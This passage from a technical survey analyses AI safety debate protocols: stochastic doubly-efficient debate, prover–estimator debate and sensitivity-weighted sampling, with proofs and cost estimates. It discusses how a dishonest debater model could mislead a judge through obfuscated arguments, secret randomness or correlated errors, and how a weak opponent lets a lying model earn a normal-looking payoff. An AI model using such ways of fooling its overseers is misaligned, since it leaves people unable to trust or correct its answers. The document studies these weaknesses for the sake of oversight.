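The deterministic protocol assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Real raters disagree, so the second protocol treats each answer as random, as if the judge asked a random person from a crowd. $M$ now answers yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no.

A written transcript no longer protects Bob. If three quarters of lawyers would approve a clause, then both "approve" and "reject" are possible entries, and Alice could pick whichever suits her at every step. The protocol therefore makes her state probabilities and takes the choice of outcome away from her. At each step:

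1. Alice states a probability $\hat p$ that the entry is yes.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. The entry is yes if the result is at most $\hat p$, and no otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute $\hat p$.

If the two numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. If the stated probability is 0.4, the entry is yes, because 0.3 is below 0.4. The separate copies ensure that neither number can depend on the other, so as long as one debater picks its number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random, whatever the other debater does.

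If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the outcome. If he stops it, the judge puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share who say yes with $\hat p$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

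The accuracy needed depends on how sensitive $M$ is to small errors, because errors too small to notice could add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz if changing every oracle probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability that $M$ answers yes by less than $K\delta$.

They compare two ways of combining a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. The first is to take the average, which is robust because it moves by at most 0.1 percentage points if every person's chance of saying yes moves by that much. The second is for $M$ to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd. If 1,000 people each give a fixed answer, $M$ is always right. If each of them instead gives the opposite answer one time in a thousand, $M$ is right about 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. $K$ is about 1 for the average and can be as large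 as the number of people for the odd-or-even question.

By Theorem 6.2, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, so in the definition's terms completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5. Honest debaters need time $O(K^2T\log T)$ and the judge needs time $O(K^2+l\log T)$. The number of human judgments is $O(K^2)$, which is constant for a procedure whose sensitivity doesn't grow with its length. $K$ is at most about $T$ for any $T$-step procedure, and the protocol saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

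The proof uses a margin $1/d$, with $d$ equal to $150K$ rounded up. If all of Alice's stated probabilities are within $1/d$ of the truth, the debate is a faithful run of $M$ with a slightly different crowd, and her small lies change the chance of a yes by at most $K/d$, or 1/150. If she misstates a probability by $3/4d$ or more, Bob almost certainly notices, because he has made his own estimate, and the judge's poll goes against her with probability at least 49/50. These two ranges overlap, so she has no lie that is both large enough to matter and small enough to survive. Adding up every way in which a false claim could get through gives

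$$\tfrac13+\tfrac1{150}+\tfrac1{25}+\tfrac1{50}=\tfrac25.$$

Bob cannot abuse his right to stop the debate, because an honest Alice's estimate passes the judge's poll with probability at least 49/50.

### What a constant number of judgments comes to

When Bob stops a debate, the judge collects $192\,d^2\ln 100$ answers. With $K=1$, $d$ is 150, so the judge needs about 19.9 million answers to settle one step.

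| $K$ | $d$ | Human answers for one disputed step | Accuracy of an honest Alice's estimates in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 20 million | 0.083 percentage points |
| 2 | 300 | 80 million | 0.042 percentage points |
| 10 | 1,500 | 2 billion | 0.0083 percentage points |

Giving 20 million answers at one minute each would take one person about 166 years of full-time work. The deterministic protocol needs only one answer, so almost all of this work comes from disagreement among raters. People could also carry out $M$ directly, which would take at most $T$ answers and give the right result with probability above 2/3. On these figures, debate saves human effort only if $M$ asks more than about 20 million questions. A user who wants 99% confidence instead of 60% has to take the majority verdict of roughly 130 debates.

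The figure is so high largely because the proof uses a convenient but loose estimate of sampling error. Replacing that estimate with Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard one, and changing nothing else reduces the figure from 20 million to 3.3 million. The judge also consults people only when Bob objects, so a debate without an objection needs no human answers. In the proposed scheme, people answer questions only during training. Once trained, the models debate without human feedback, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob finds fault with it.

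The ICML version has the same constants as the preprint. The accompanying proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, uses different constants. In both versions of the paper, readers are told to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description published with the code, the Lean proof covers correctness. It counts only oracle questions as time and leaves out memory. It also requires a slightly weaker condition on $M$, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

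The Lean version also simplifies the coin toss. In the code Irving (2023) posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, the random choice is a fixed part of the protocol, so the debaters no longer produce it together. The computer-checked theorem therefore assumes a fair coin. It gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5, which Irving clarified are probabilities of success. The soundness figure is honest Bob's chance of winning, and corresponds to the paper's 2/5 for a lying Alice.

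### The five tests

Doubly-efficient debate passes the first test because its theorems cover every possible opponent. It also passes the second, because an honest debater needs little more than $T$, the time it takes to run $M$. However, $M$ has to be a procedure whose every step a person could judge, and such a procedure can be very long.

On the third test, the honest strategies are explicit. Alice runs $M$ and reports what happens, and Bob runs $M$ and points out the first discrepancy. In the noisy version, both estimate each probability by sampling their own predictions of human answers, and Bob objects if their estimates differ by at least $1/2d$.

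The guarantee also holds for each question separately. In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a zero-sum game for each question $x$. In each game, the honest debater has an efficient strategy that secures a payoff of at least $c$ or $1-s$. If Alice lies on only one question in a million, she still loses to the honest Bob on that question.

For the fifth test, suppose Alice chooses which answer to defend. In any exact equilibrium she defends the right one, since she can win with probability at least 3/5 by making a true claim, but at most 2/5 by making a false one against Bob's best reply. In an approximate equilibrium, suppose neither player could raise its chance of winning by more than $\alpha$, and Alice lies in a fraction $f$ of debates. Alice could replace her lies with honest claims, or Bob could answer her lies with honest play. The gains from these two changes add up to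 at least $f(c-s)$, and each is at most $\alpha$, so $f$ is at most $2\alpha/(c-s)$. This bound is $2\alpha$ in the deterministic protocol and $10\alpha$ in the noisy one. Repeating the noisy debate and taking the majority verdict brings its bound closer to $2\alpha$.

All of this assumes that the oracle's answers are the right standard. If people systematically misjudge some question, an honest debater in this model has to predict their mistaken answer.

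### What Alice has to write and predict

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses how a human-checkable argument may be far longer than the computation that led a model to its answer. Human judgment is a computation, and it is usually assumed that any computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. On that assumption, the model's reasoning has a human-checkable version that is only polynomially longer. But the length could be squared, in which case a model that reached its answer in a million steps would have to write out a trillion. A model may also have learned shortcuts from its training data that people could verify only by going through a comparable amount of material. Debaters could save work by expanding only the steps that Bob disputes, but then Alice can again make obfuscated arguments.

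In the caffeine example, the researcher might supply a plan for the review, or might just ask whether caffeine helps and leave Alice to come up with the plan. Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 extend the two protocols to the second case. Alice first writes down a proposed solution, called a witness, and the debate is then about whether $M$ would accept it. With noisy judgments, this covers the problems in MA with human judgment added as an oracle. Barnes and Christiano thought MA marked the limit of what a judge could trust. The theorems assume that the honest Alice already has the witness, and they don't count the search for it toward her time limit. If a good plan exists but no model can find it, the theorems don't give Alice a winning strategy.

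Accurate prediction may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. In the deterministic protocol, one wrong prediction anywhere in the transcript lets Bob win. If an honest Alice predicts human answers correctly 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, she will still make at least one mistake in 63% of transcripts with 10,000 oracle questions, and an unlimited Bob will find it.

The protocol tolerates little error even when human judgments are noisy. With $K=1$, if Alice misestimates the share of people who would say yes by a quarter of a percentage point at a single step, Bob can dispute that step and win with probability at least 49/50. Bob needs similar precision to know when to object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may attribute too much power to AI systems here, and leave open whether honest debaters could still win with only approximately correct predictions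 of human judgment.

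## Prover–estimator debate: more problems, with an average-case equilibrium guarantee

Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, so it can't handle arguments too long to write out. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to debates in which Alice expands only the part under dispute, but changed Bob's job. In their prover–estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice can gain only by showing that his estimates are off in a particular direction.

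Code review shows why this job is easier. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement of the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), describes a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. The reviewer will usually lose a debate that requires pointing to a bug, but can correctly say that each part may well be wrong without finding one.

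The protocol applies to yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a fast procedure with access to human judgment could check. The proof forms a tree of depth $d$. Each claim splits into $q$ sub-claims, an agreed rule called the aggregator computes the claim's truth from theirs, and a person can judge the claims at the bottom. An honest Alice must know whether any sub-claim that might come up is true, but she never writes out the whole tree. This makes the protocol useful for problems where a model can correctly judge many more sub-claims than it could write out.

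The first version of the paper had an error in a central definition. The corrected version, dated 23 July 2026, has different rules, payoffs and bounds.

### One debate, round by round

In the corrected protocol, Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob states his probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw then picks yes with Bob's probability and no otherwise. Alice earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if the draw matches her answer, where $\rho$ limits how fragile her argument may be.

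Each round $k$, counting down from $d$ to 1, starts with one claim and Bob's probability $\hat p$ that it is true:

1. Alice says whether $\hat p$ is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers, meaning a probability for each of the $2^q$ patterns of true and false.
4. A random draw picks one pattern from Bob's distribution, and the aggregator turns it into a verdict $v$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice receives $(v-\hat p)/\rho^k$ if she said "too low", minus that amount if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
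5. Alice chooses one sub-claim for the next round. The new $\hat p$ is Bob's marginal probability for it, which is the total probability of all the patterns in which it is true.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgment replaces $v$. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence the person needs, so Alice can't tailor it to the branch she has chosen. The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum.

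The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ in each round. With $\rho=1.5$ and $d=5$, Alice can earn 0.09 at the opening, and the multipliers in the following rounds are 0.13, 0.20, 0.30, 0.44, 0.67 and 1. The whole debate uses one human judgment.

Before the last round, the payments depend only on how Bob's statements compare with each other. Suppose he first gives a claim a probability of 30%, but his distribution over the sub-claims then makes it true 80% of the time. If Alice said "too low", she earns half the stake on average.

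### Why an obfuscated argument earns nothing

In the simplest obfuscated argument, Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. In 2018-style debate, Bob has to pick one to challenge, and he picks a true one nine times out of ten.

Here Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one sub-claim is false, and that each has a 1/10 chance of being the false one. Every pattern in his distribution contains one false sub-claim, so the verdict is always "false". That agrees with his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency check.

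She now has to choose a sub-claim, and Bob's probability for it is 90%. If a person judges it next and she says "too low", she gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0.$$

Saying "too high" also has an expected payoff of zero. In general, with $q$ sub-claims, Bob assigns each a $1/q$ chance of being false, and none of Alice's choices or guesses has a positive expected payoff.

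Alice can obfuscate again by splitting the chosen sub-claim into ten parts, one of which is false if the sub-claim is false. Bob then gives each part a 1/100 chance of being false, which is again the right estimate. He only has to report these probabilities, whereas in Barnes and Christiano's version of the game he had to reach the flaw.

He needs to give a joint distribution. If he gave each of the ten sub-claims an independent 1/10 chance of being false, all ten would be true with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. That conflicts with his estimate of zero for the main claim, and if Alice had said "too low", she would collect about a third of the stake.

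### Stability, and why the stakes have to grow

Bob could misuse the same uncertainty against an honest Alice. If her claim is true because all ten of its sub-claims are true, he can give the same estimates as before. Each is off by only ten percentage points, but together they make her claim look certainly false. The protocol therefore has to restrict honest arguments to those where small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the claim.

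The restriction is $\rho$-stability. Let $z$ be the true answers to the sub-claims, and let $M$ be the aggregator. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable at a claim if, for every $\epsilon>0$ and every joint distribution over answers $z'$,

$$\Pr[z'_i\neq z_i]\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\epsilon.$$

For a claim that needs all $q$ of its sub-claims, $\rho$ equals $q$, because Bob can spread one error evenly over them. For a majority vote among three true sub-claims, an error needs two of the three to fail. If a random pair always fails, each sub-claim fails two thirds of the time, so $\rho=1/(2/3)=1.5$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. Overturning the majority takes a quarter of the favourable studies, which makes $\rho=4$. (The same number is known in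 complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity.)

$\rho$ depends on the margin of the vote as well as the rule. If only two of the three sub-claims are true, one mistake flips the result, and $\rho$ rises from 1.5 to 2.

Suppose an honest Alice rightly answers yes, supporting her answer with a majority vote over three true sub-claims, and Bob gives her answer a probability of 40%. He is off by 60 percentage points, and she says "too low". If he then admits that the three sub-claims are true, she wins 0.6 times the stake. To avoid this loss, he needs a distribution in which the majority fails 60% of the time. By stability, he must then be wrong by at least $0.6/1.5=0.4$ on at least one sub-claim, and Alice picks the one where he is furthest off.

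Bob's error can therefore shrink by a factor of at most 1.5 per round, while the stake grows by the same factor, so he can delay the penalty but not reduce it. In the last round, a person judges the claim.

The completeness proof adds this up. Let $e_{d+1}$ be Bob's error in his opening estimate and $e_k$ his largest error in round $k$. Compared with telling the truth, his lies gain him at most

$$\frac{e_{d+1}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\rho e_k-e_{k+1}}{\rho^{k}}-e_1 \;=\; -\,e_{d+1}\left(\frac1{\rho^{d}}-\frac1{\rho^{d+1}}\right).$$

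Each term in the sum cancels part of the next, and what remains is never positive when $\rho\ge1$. Bob does best by being honest, and Alice then earns exactly the opening payment of $1/\rho^{d+1}$.

### The error in the 2025 definition

The original definition of stability limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities (each sub-claim's chance of being true given the answers to the earlier ones), but it should have limited his errors in marginal probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors of the paper.

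The difference shows up when errors are correlated. Suppose three sub-claims are true, and Bob assigns a 10% chance to all three being false and a 90% chance to all three being true. He is off by only ten percentage points on any sub-claim Alice might choose. But if the first sub-claim is assumed false, he is certain that the second is false too, so that conditional probability is completely wrong. A definition that allows only small conditional errors therefore excludes this Bob, although he is a legal opponent.

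With this Bob, a majority of the three fails 10% of the time, but it would fail only 2.8% of the time if the 10% errors were independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* analyzes the same problem for a vote among many pieces of evidence. If the pieces share a blind spot, adding more of them doesn't make the vote safer, even though each piece looks as reliable as before. With a correlation of even 0.01 between errors, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces.

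The correction removes two claims that Brown-Cohen and Irving made in their announcement. They had illustrated stability with an example in which Alice's argument should make Bob 95% confident in the main claim if he is 90% confident in each sub-claim. Under the corrected definition, no decomposition whose sub-claims affect the result can meet that standard. Bob can always put his 10% of doubt on a combination of failures that overturns the main claim, so $\rho$ is at least 1 and his doubt need not shrink from the sub-claims to the main claim.

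They had also announced a theorem that stable arguments exist whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent evidence. Its proof combined the evidence by repeated majority votes, a technique von Neumann used to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The corrected paper no longer contains this theorem, so it is less clear than it seemed in 2025 how many real arguments are stable.

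### Two guarantees with different orders

Theorem 6.1 gives the protocol's completeness and soundness. Let $\mathcal A$ be Alice's finite set of strategies and $V$ her total payoff.

For completeness, Alice needs a strategy in $\mathcal A$ that answers the question and every possible sub-claim correctly, and her decomposition must be $\rho$-stable at every claim the debate might reach. Each condition may fail on a fraction $\gamma$ of questions. Then there is one Alice who, against every Bob of any size, earns

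$$\mathbb E[V]\ge\frac1{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on each question outside a set that makes up at most $2\gamma$ of the total. The average is only over the random draws within the debate.

For soundness, every Alice in $\mathcal A$ has some Bob, whose size the theorem limits, such that

$$\mathbb E[V]\le\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is as small as desired if Bob is large enough. This average also runs over the questions. An Alice who is always wrong earns at most $\eta$, and one who is right on 70% of questions earns at most 70% of the honest payoff plus $\eta$.

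The honest Alice is thus a single strategy that works against every Bob, while Bob's strategy may depend on which Alice he faces and only has to do well on average. Soundness is stronger than completeness in another way, because it doesn't require stability. Even if Alice chooses fragile decompositions or sub-claims that nobody can answer, the right Bob keeps her payoff low. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. If honest Alice has no stable argument, the protocol may not reward her for a correct answer, but it still doesn't reward false ones.

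The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out were also fragile. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think the protocol solved the original examples.

### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

In the ten-part example, Bob's estimates are easy to write down because the debaters know nothing that distinguishes the parts. Usually Alice knows something that does, and Bob must account for everything she could use against him. The soundness proof uses a kind of indistinguishability to do this.

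If the answers to the sub-claims really were random draws from Bob's distribution, his probabilities would be exactly right, and Alice couldn't gain by betting against them. If nothing she can compute distinguishes that case from the real one, she can't gain in the real one either.

Formally, the proof uses a family $\mathcal F$ of tests. A test is a small computation that may run Alice and returns a number between $-1$ and 1. One test, for example, computes her payoff in a given round. Let $g(x)$ be the distribution of the true answers in situation $x$, and $h(x)$ Bob's distribution. Bob's estimates pass if, for every test $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

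$$\left|\mathbb E_{x,\;z\sim g(x)}[f(x,z,h(x))]-\mathbb E_{x,\;z\sim h(x)}[f(x,z,h(x))]\right|<\delta.$$

Dwork and colleagues introduced a nearly identical condition in 2021 under the name outcome indistinguishability.

The condition applies on average over situations, so Bob may be badly wrong about a particular sub-claim as long as Alice can't reliably pick out the cases where he is wrong in a known direction. In each round she can gain at most $\delta$ from errors in the estimate Bob brings into the round and at most $\delta$ from errors in his new distribution. The opening adds at most another $\delta$, so her extra gain over the whole debate is at most $(2d+1)\delta$, which the proof sets equal to $\eta$.

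It remains to show that a fairly small Bob can pass all these tests. The proof builds him by online gradient descent, a method that repeatedly corrects an estimate in the direction that reduces its latest loss:

1. Start with a Bob who considers all $2^q$ patterns equally likely.
2. Look for a test on which his estimates and the true answers differ by at least $\delta$ on average.
3. Adjust his probabilities to reduce that difference, and make sure that they still add up to 1.
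4. Repeat until he fails no test.

A standard bound on regret limits how many corrections this process can make. Regret is a learner's loss beyond the smallest loss it could have had, which is zero here because a Bob who always gave the true answers would have no loss. Under the bound, the average loss over $T$ corrections is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The process makes a correction only when the loss is at least $\delta$, so it must stop after a number of corrections proportional to $2^q/\delta^2$. The final Bob is a circuit that applies the stored corrections in order, running Alice when a correction requires it.

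Nobody can carry out this construction, because step 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that computing those can take exponential time. The finished Bob doesn't need the true answers, but working out which corrections to store in him does. So the proof establishes that a small Bob exists without giving a way to find him. Training would have to find him using only the consistency payments and one human judgment per debate. In a comment on the announcement, Jacob Pfau asked whether this kind of existence result might be too weak to matter in practice, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

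### Where Bob depends on Alice

The soundness proof first fixes Alice's strategy, and Bob then depends on it in three ways. The tests he must pass run her strategy, and so does his own circuit. The proof also tunes his estimates to the sub-claims that come up, which depend on how she splits claims and which branch she follows. If Alice switches to a different strategy, she produces new sub-claims, and Bob's estimates for those can be arbitrarily bad.

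As in the three-step game, the minimax theorem could give us a single Bob who works against every Alice only if the guarantee also covered an Alice who randomises. But Theorem 6.1 covers only individual strategies in $\mathcal A$, which are all fixed functions.

What is missing is a soundness theorem for a randomised Alice. Suppose someone draws Alice from $\mathcal A$ at random, with probabilities that Bob knows, but doesn't tell him which Alice he faces. For every such lottery, there would have to be a Bob of limited size who achieves

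$$\mathbb E\left[V-\frac{\mathbf 1(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}}\right]\le\eta,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The minimax theorem would then provide one randomised Bob with the same guarantee against every Alice in $\mathcal A$.

Part of the existing proof would help, because the limit on Bob's size doesn't depend on how many tests he must pass. He could face the tests of every Alice at once if they all led to the same mixture of sub-claims, but they don't. Alice's next move also depends on which strategy the lottery picked, and Bob sees only the sub-claims she offers.

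This gap could be an obstacle. Suppose Alice multiplies primes to get three large numbers, then makes a claim about the factors of each. Exactly one claim is false, and she knows which. If her choice of primes is a fixed function of the question, Bob can rerun her strategy and find the false claim too. If she picks the primes at random and keeps them secret, a Bob of similar speed may have no better option than to give each claim a 2/3 probability of being true. Alice then chooses the false claim, says Bob's probability is too high, and gains two thirds of the stake when a person judges it.

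A reader of the announcement asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two have the same heuristics, for example because they are the same or similar models. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or context, Irving expects she can't hide things from him. The guarantee wouldn't hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

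Even if someone proved the missing theorem, the resulting Bob would still be good only on average over the questions.

### What Bob costs

The theorem limits Bob to a circuit whose size is proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and each gate may run Alice once. The exponential term in $q$ arises because Bob keeps a separate probability for every pattern of answers. The error term $\eta$ must also be small compared with the honest payoff of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, or a liar could earn as much as an honest Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore set $\eta=\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ for their equilibrium result, where $\epsilon$ now stands for a tolerated share of wrong answers.

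Majority votes among three true sub-claims give $q=3$ and $\rho=1.5$. With $d=5$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, $\eta$ is about 0.0018, and the formula gives

$$\frac{3\times 2^{9}\times 25}{0.0018^2}\,n\approx 1.2\times10^{10}\,n$$

before any hidden constants. (The result uses the unrounded value of $\eta$.) For a question 1,000 bits long, that is about 12 trillion gates. Other depths give the following figures:

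| Depth $d$ | End points in the full tree | Honest Alice's payoff | Bound on Bob's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.30 | $1.7\times10^{8}\,n$ |
| 5 | 243 | 0.088 | $1.2\times10^{10}\,n$ |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.012 | $2.9\times10^{12}\,n$ |

At depth 5, people could judge all 243 end points themselves, so the protocol is useful only for much larger trees. Bob's size grows by a factor of roughly $\rho^2=2.25$ per level and the tree's by a factor of 3, so the tree eventually becomes larger than Bob. On these numbers that takes about 87 levels, even without counting $n$ and the hidden constants.

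More generally, this bound beats an exhaustive search only if $q$ is larger than $\rho^2$. A two-thirds majority has $\rho=4$, so $q$ must be at least 17 sub-claims per split, which makes $2^{3q}$ at least about $2\times10^{15}$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant, so the computation Bob needs is polynomial, but $2^{3q}$ can still be enormous.

All these figures are upper limits from a proof that has to cover every possible Alice. Bob needed hardly any computation against the ten-part obfuscated argument. A trained Bob may need far less than these limits, but no one has yet proved how much less.

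The protocol has a clearer advantage in giving training a useful signal more often. If Bob had to find the flaw by choosing sub-claims at random, he would catch a lie in only one of $3^5=243$ debates at depth 5. Under this protocol, the difference between honest and dishonest payoffs is on the order of $1/\rho^d$, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a useful signal after a number of debates proportional to $\rho^d$, about 8 in this example. Noise may raise that number, because Alice's gain or loss in a single debate can be several times her average honest payoff.

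### Honest answers at equilibrium

Theorem 6.2 turns these guarantees into a statement about Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads and each player may fall short of the best available payoff by a small amount $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha<\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and suppose that Alice can answer every sub-claim, and that her argument is stable, each on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. Then in every such equilibrium,

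$$\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]>1-5\epsilon.$$

The proof compares Alice's equilibrium payoff with what she would earn by switching to the honest strategy. If she is wrong on a fraction $f$ of questions, some Bob can limit her payoff to $(1-f)/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$, and the equilibrium Bob does at most $\alpha$ worse than that Bob. The honest strategy would earn her at least $(1-2\epsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$. Since switching can gain her at most $\alpha$, $f$ must be less than $5\epsilon$. The $5\epsilon$ consists of $2\epsilon$ for questions without a good honest argument, $\epsilon$ for Bob's imperfect estimates, and $2\epsilon$ for the two players' imperfect play.

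With $\epsilon=0.02$, Alice answers more than 90% of questions correctly. In the depth-5 example, this requires both players to be within 0.0018 of their best payoff and both conditions on Alice's arguments to hold for 99.8% of questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. If she has no stable arguments that she can defend, her payoff should fall below a known threshold. If it stays close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$, she should be answering correctly.

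That second inference fails if Bob plays badly. Suppose Bob assigns a probability of 100% to everything Alice asserts, and Alice answers every question incorrectly. The opening draw always matches her answer, so she earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$. She then says "about right" in every later round, which doesn't change her payoff. At depth 5 she earns 0.088, the same as an honest Alice earns against a perfect Bob.

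A low payoff is better evidence. Where the completeness conditions hold, the honest strategy earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against every Bob, so an Alice who earns clearly less than that isn't playing it. A payoff well above $1/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$ shows that Bob is far from his best reply. A payoff that looks normal is harder to interpret. Developers could freeze Alice and train new Bobs against her to see whether any of them lowers her payoff, but even if none does, a better Bob might still exist.

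To reduce this risk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has nearly caught up with her. They also suggest taking his estimates from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers, or from the frequencies of answers in repeated samples. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) updated Bob at every iteration and Alice at every fifth, but their models still settled into degenerate strategies.

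### The five tests

Alice and Bob do so differently on the first four tests that each needs a separate column:

| Test | Honest Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Covers opponents outside a bounded set | Yes, Bobs of any size | No, only Alices in $\mathcal A$ |
| Strategy is efficient | Yes, if she can find stable decompositions and answer their sub-claims | Polynomial relative to Alice for constant $q$, but with a very large bound |
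| Someone can write the strategy down | Yes: "answer truthfully and pursue Bob's largest error" | No, the proof shows only that he exists |
| Holds for each question | Yes, outside a small set | No, only on average |

On the fifth test, Theorem 6.2 covers every approximate equilibrium in which Alice leads, but only with fixed strategies. There is no soundness theorem for a randomised Alice, so the honesty guarantee for these Stackelberg equilibria doesn't extend to Nash equilibria.

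The fourth test uses an average, so errors can be concentrated in one area. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the theorem allows Alice to be wrong about every question on code security, if those make up one question in twenty and she answers the rest correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was necessary but left open how to prove it. In October 2026, Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who had corrected the definition published a protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems (Li et al.). They consider the old protocol's Stackelberg guarantee much weaker because the winning Bob can depend on Alice in complicated ways. They also say that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable in practice, but they report no experiment comparing the two.

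## Debate by sensitivity-weighted sampling: the worst-case guarantee recovered

In prover–estimator debate, Bob has to produce probabilities that a particular Alice can't tell from the truth, so his strategy depends on hers. Li and colleagues remove this dependence by making Alice commit to an answer for every sub-claim. Bob then picks one sub-claim at random for the next round. He calculates the odds of picking each one from the aggregator and Alice's answers, without estimating whether any answer is true. Bob can therefore use the same honest strategy against every Alice on every question.

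Suppose an AI agent has written a social-science paper, and Alice claims that one of its modelling assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept her claim if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support the assumption. Alice says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the probability that she lied about it is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

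If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie can create a false majority, and Bob's chance drops to 1/50. The protocol therefore lets him reject arguments as delicate as this one.

### Measuring how well a lie can hide

Fractional block sensitivity measures this delicacy for any aggregator. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims changes the aggregator's verdict. When Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, and no block with fewer than 17 of them is sensitive.

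An older measure, block sensitivity, counts how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without overlapping. The 66 papers make three blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over. As Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, explain, the fractional version lets blocks overlap and gives each one a weight, as long as the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible. With $f$ for the aggregator, $z$ for Alice's answers and $B$ ranging over the sensitive blocks,

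$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\max\Big\{\sum_B w_B \;:\; w_B\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every sub-claim } i\Big\}.$$

The weights also give Alice a way to hide a lie. If she draws a block with probability proportional to its weight and lies about every sub-claim in it, she always changes the verdict, but she lies about any given sub-claim with probability at most $1/\mathrm{fbs}$. In prover–estimator debate, a dishonest Bob could use the same weights to cast doubt on a true claim while being only slightly wrong about each sub-claim. This is why a decomposition is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most $\rho$, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved.

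Every linear program of this kind has a partner, called its dual. The dual puts weights $t_i$ on the sub-claims instead of the blocks. Every sensitive block must contain a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to use as little weight as possible:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\min\Big\{\sum_i t_i \;:\; t_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i\in B} t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B\Big\}.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the maximum as packing blocks together and the minimum as hitting all of them. The two are equal by linear programming duality. Bob uses the dual weights to choose where to look.

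We can find the value for a particular aggregator by finding block weights and sub-claim weights with the same total. If all $q$ sub-claims must be true and Alice says they are, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each block a weight of 1 makes the total $q$, as does giving each sub-claim a weight of 1, so the value is $q$. For 66 of 99 papers, a weight of $1/17$ on each of the 66 gives a total of $66/17$, and spreading weight evenly over all blocks of 17 can give the same total.

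| Aggregator | Alice's answers | Fractional block sensitivity | Bob's chance of landing on a lie, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true | 99 true | 99 | 1.0% |
| Majority of 99 | 50 true | 50 | 2.0% |
| Majority of 99 | 66 true | 66/17, about 3.9 | 25.8% |
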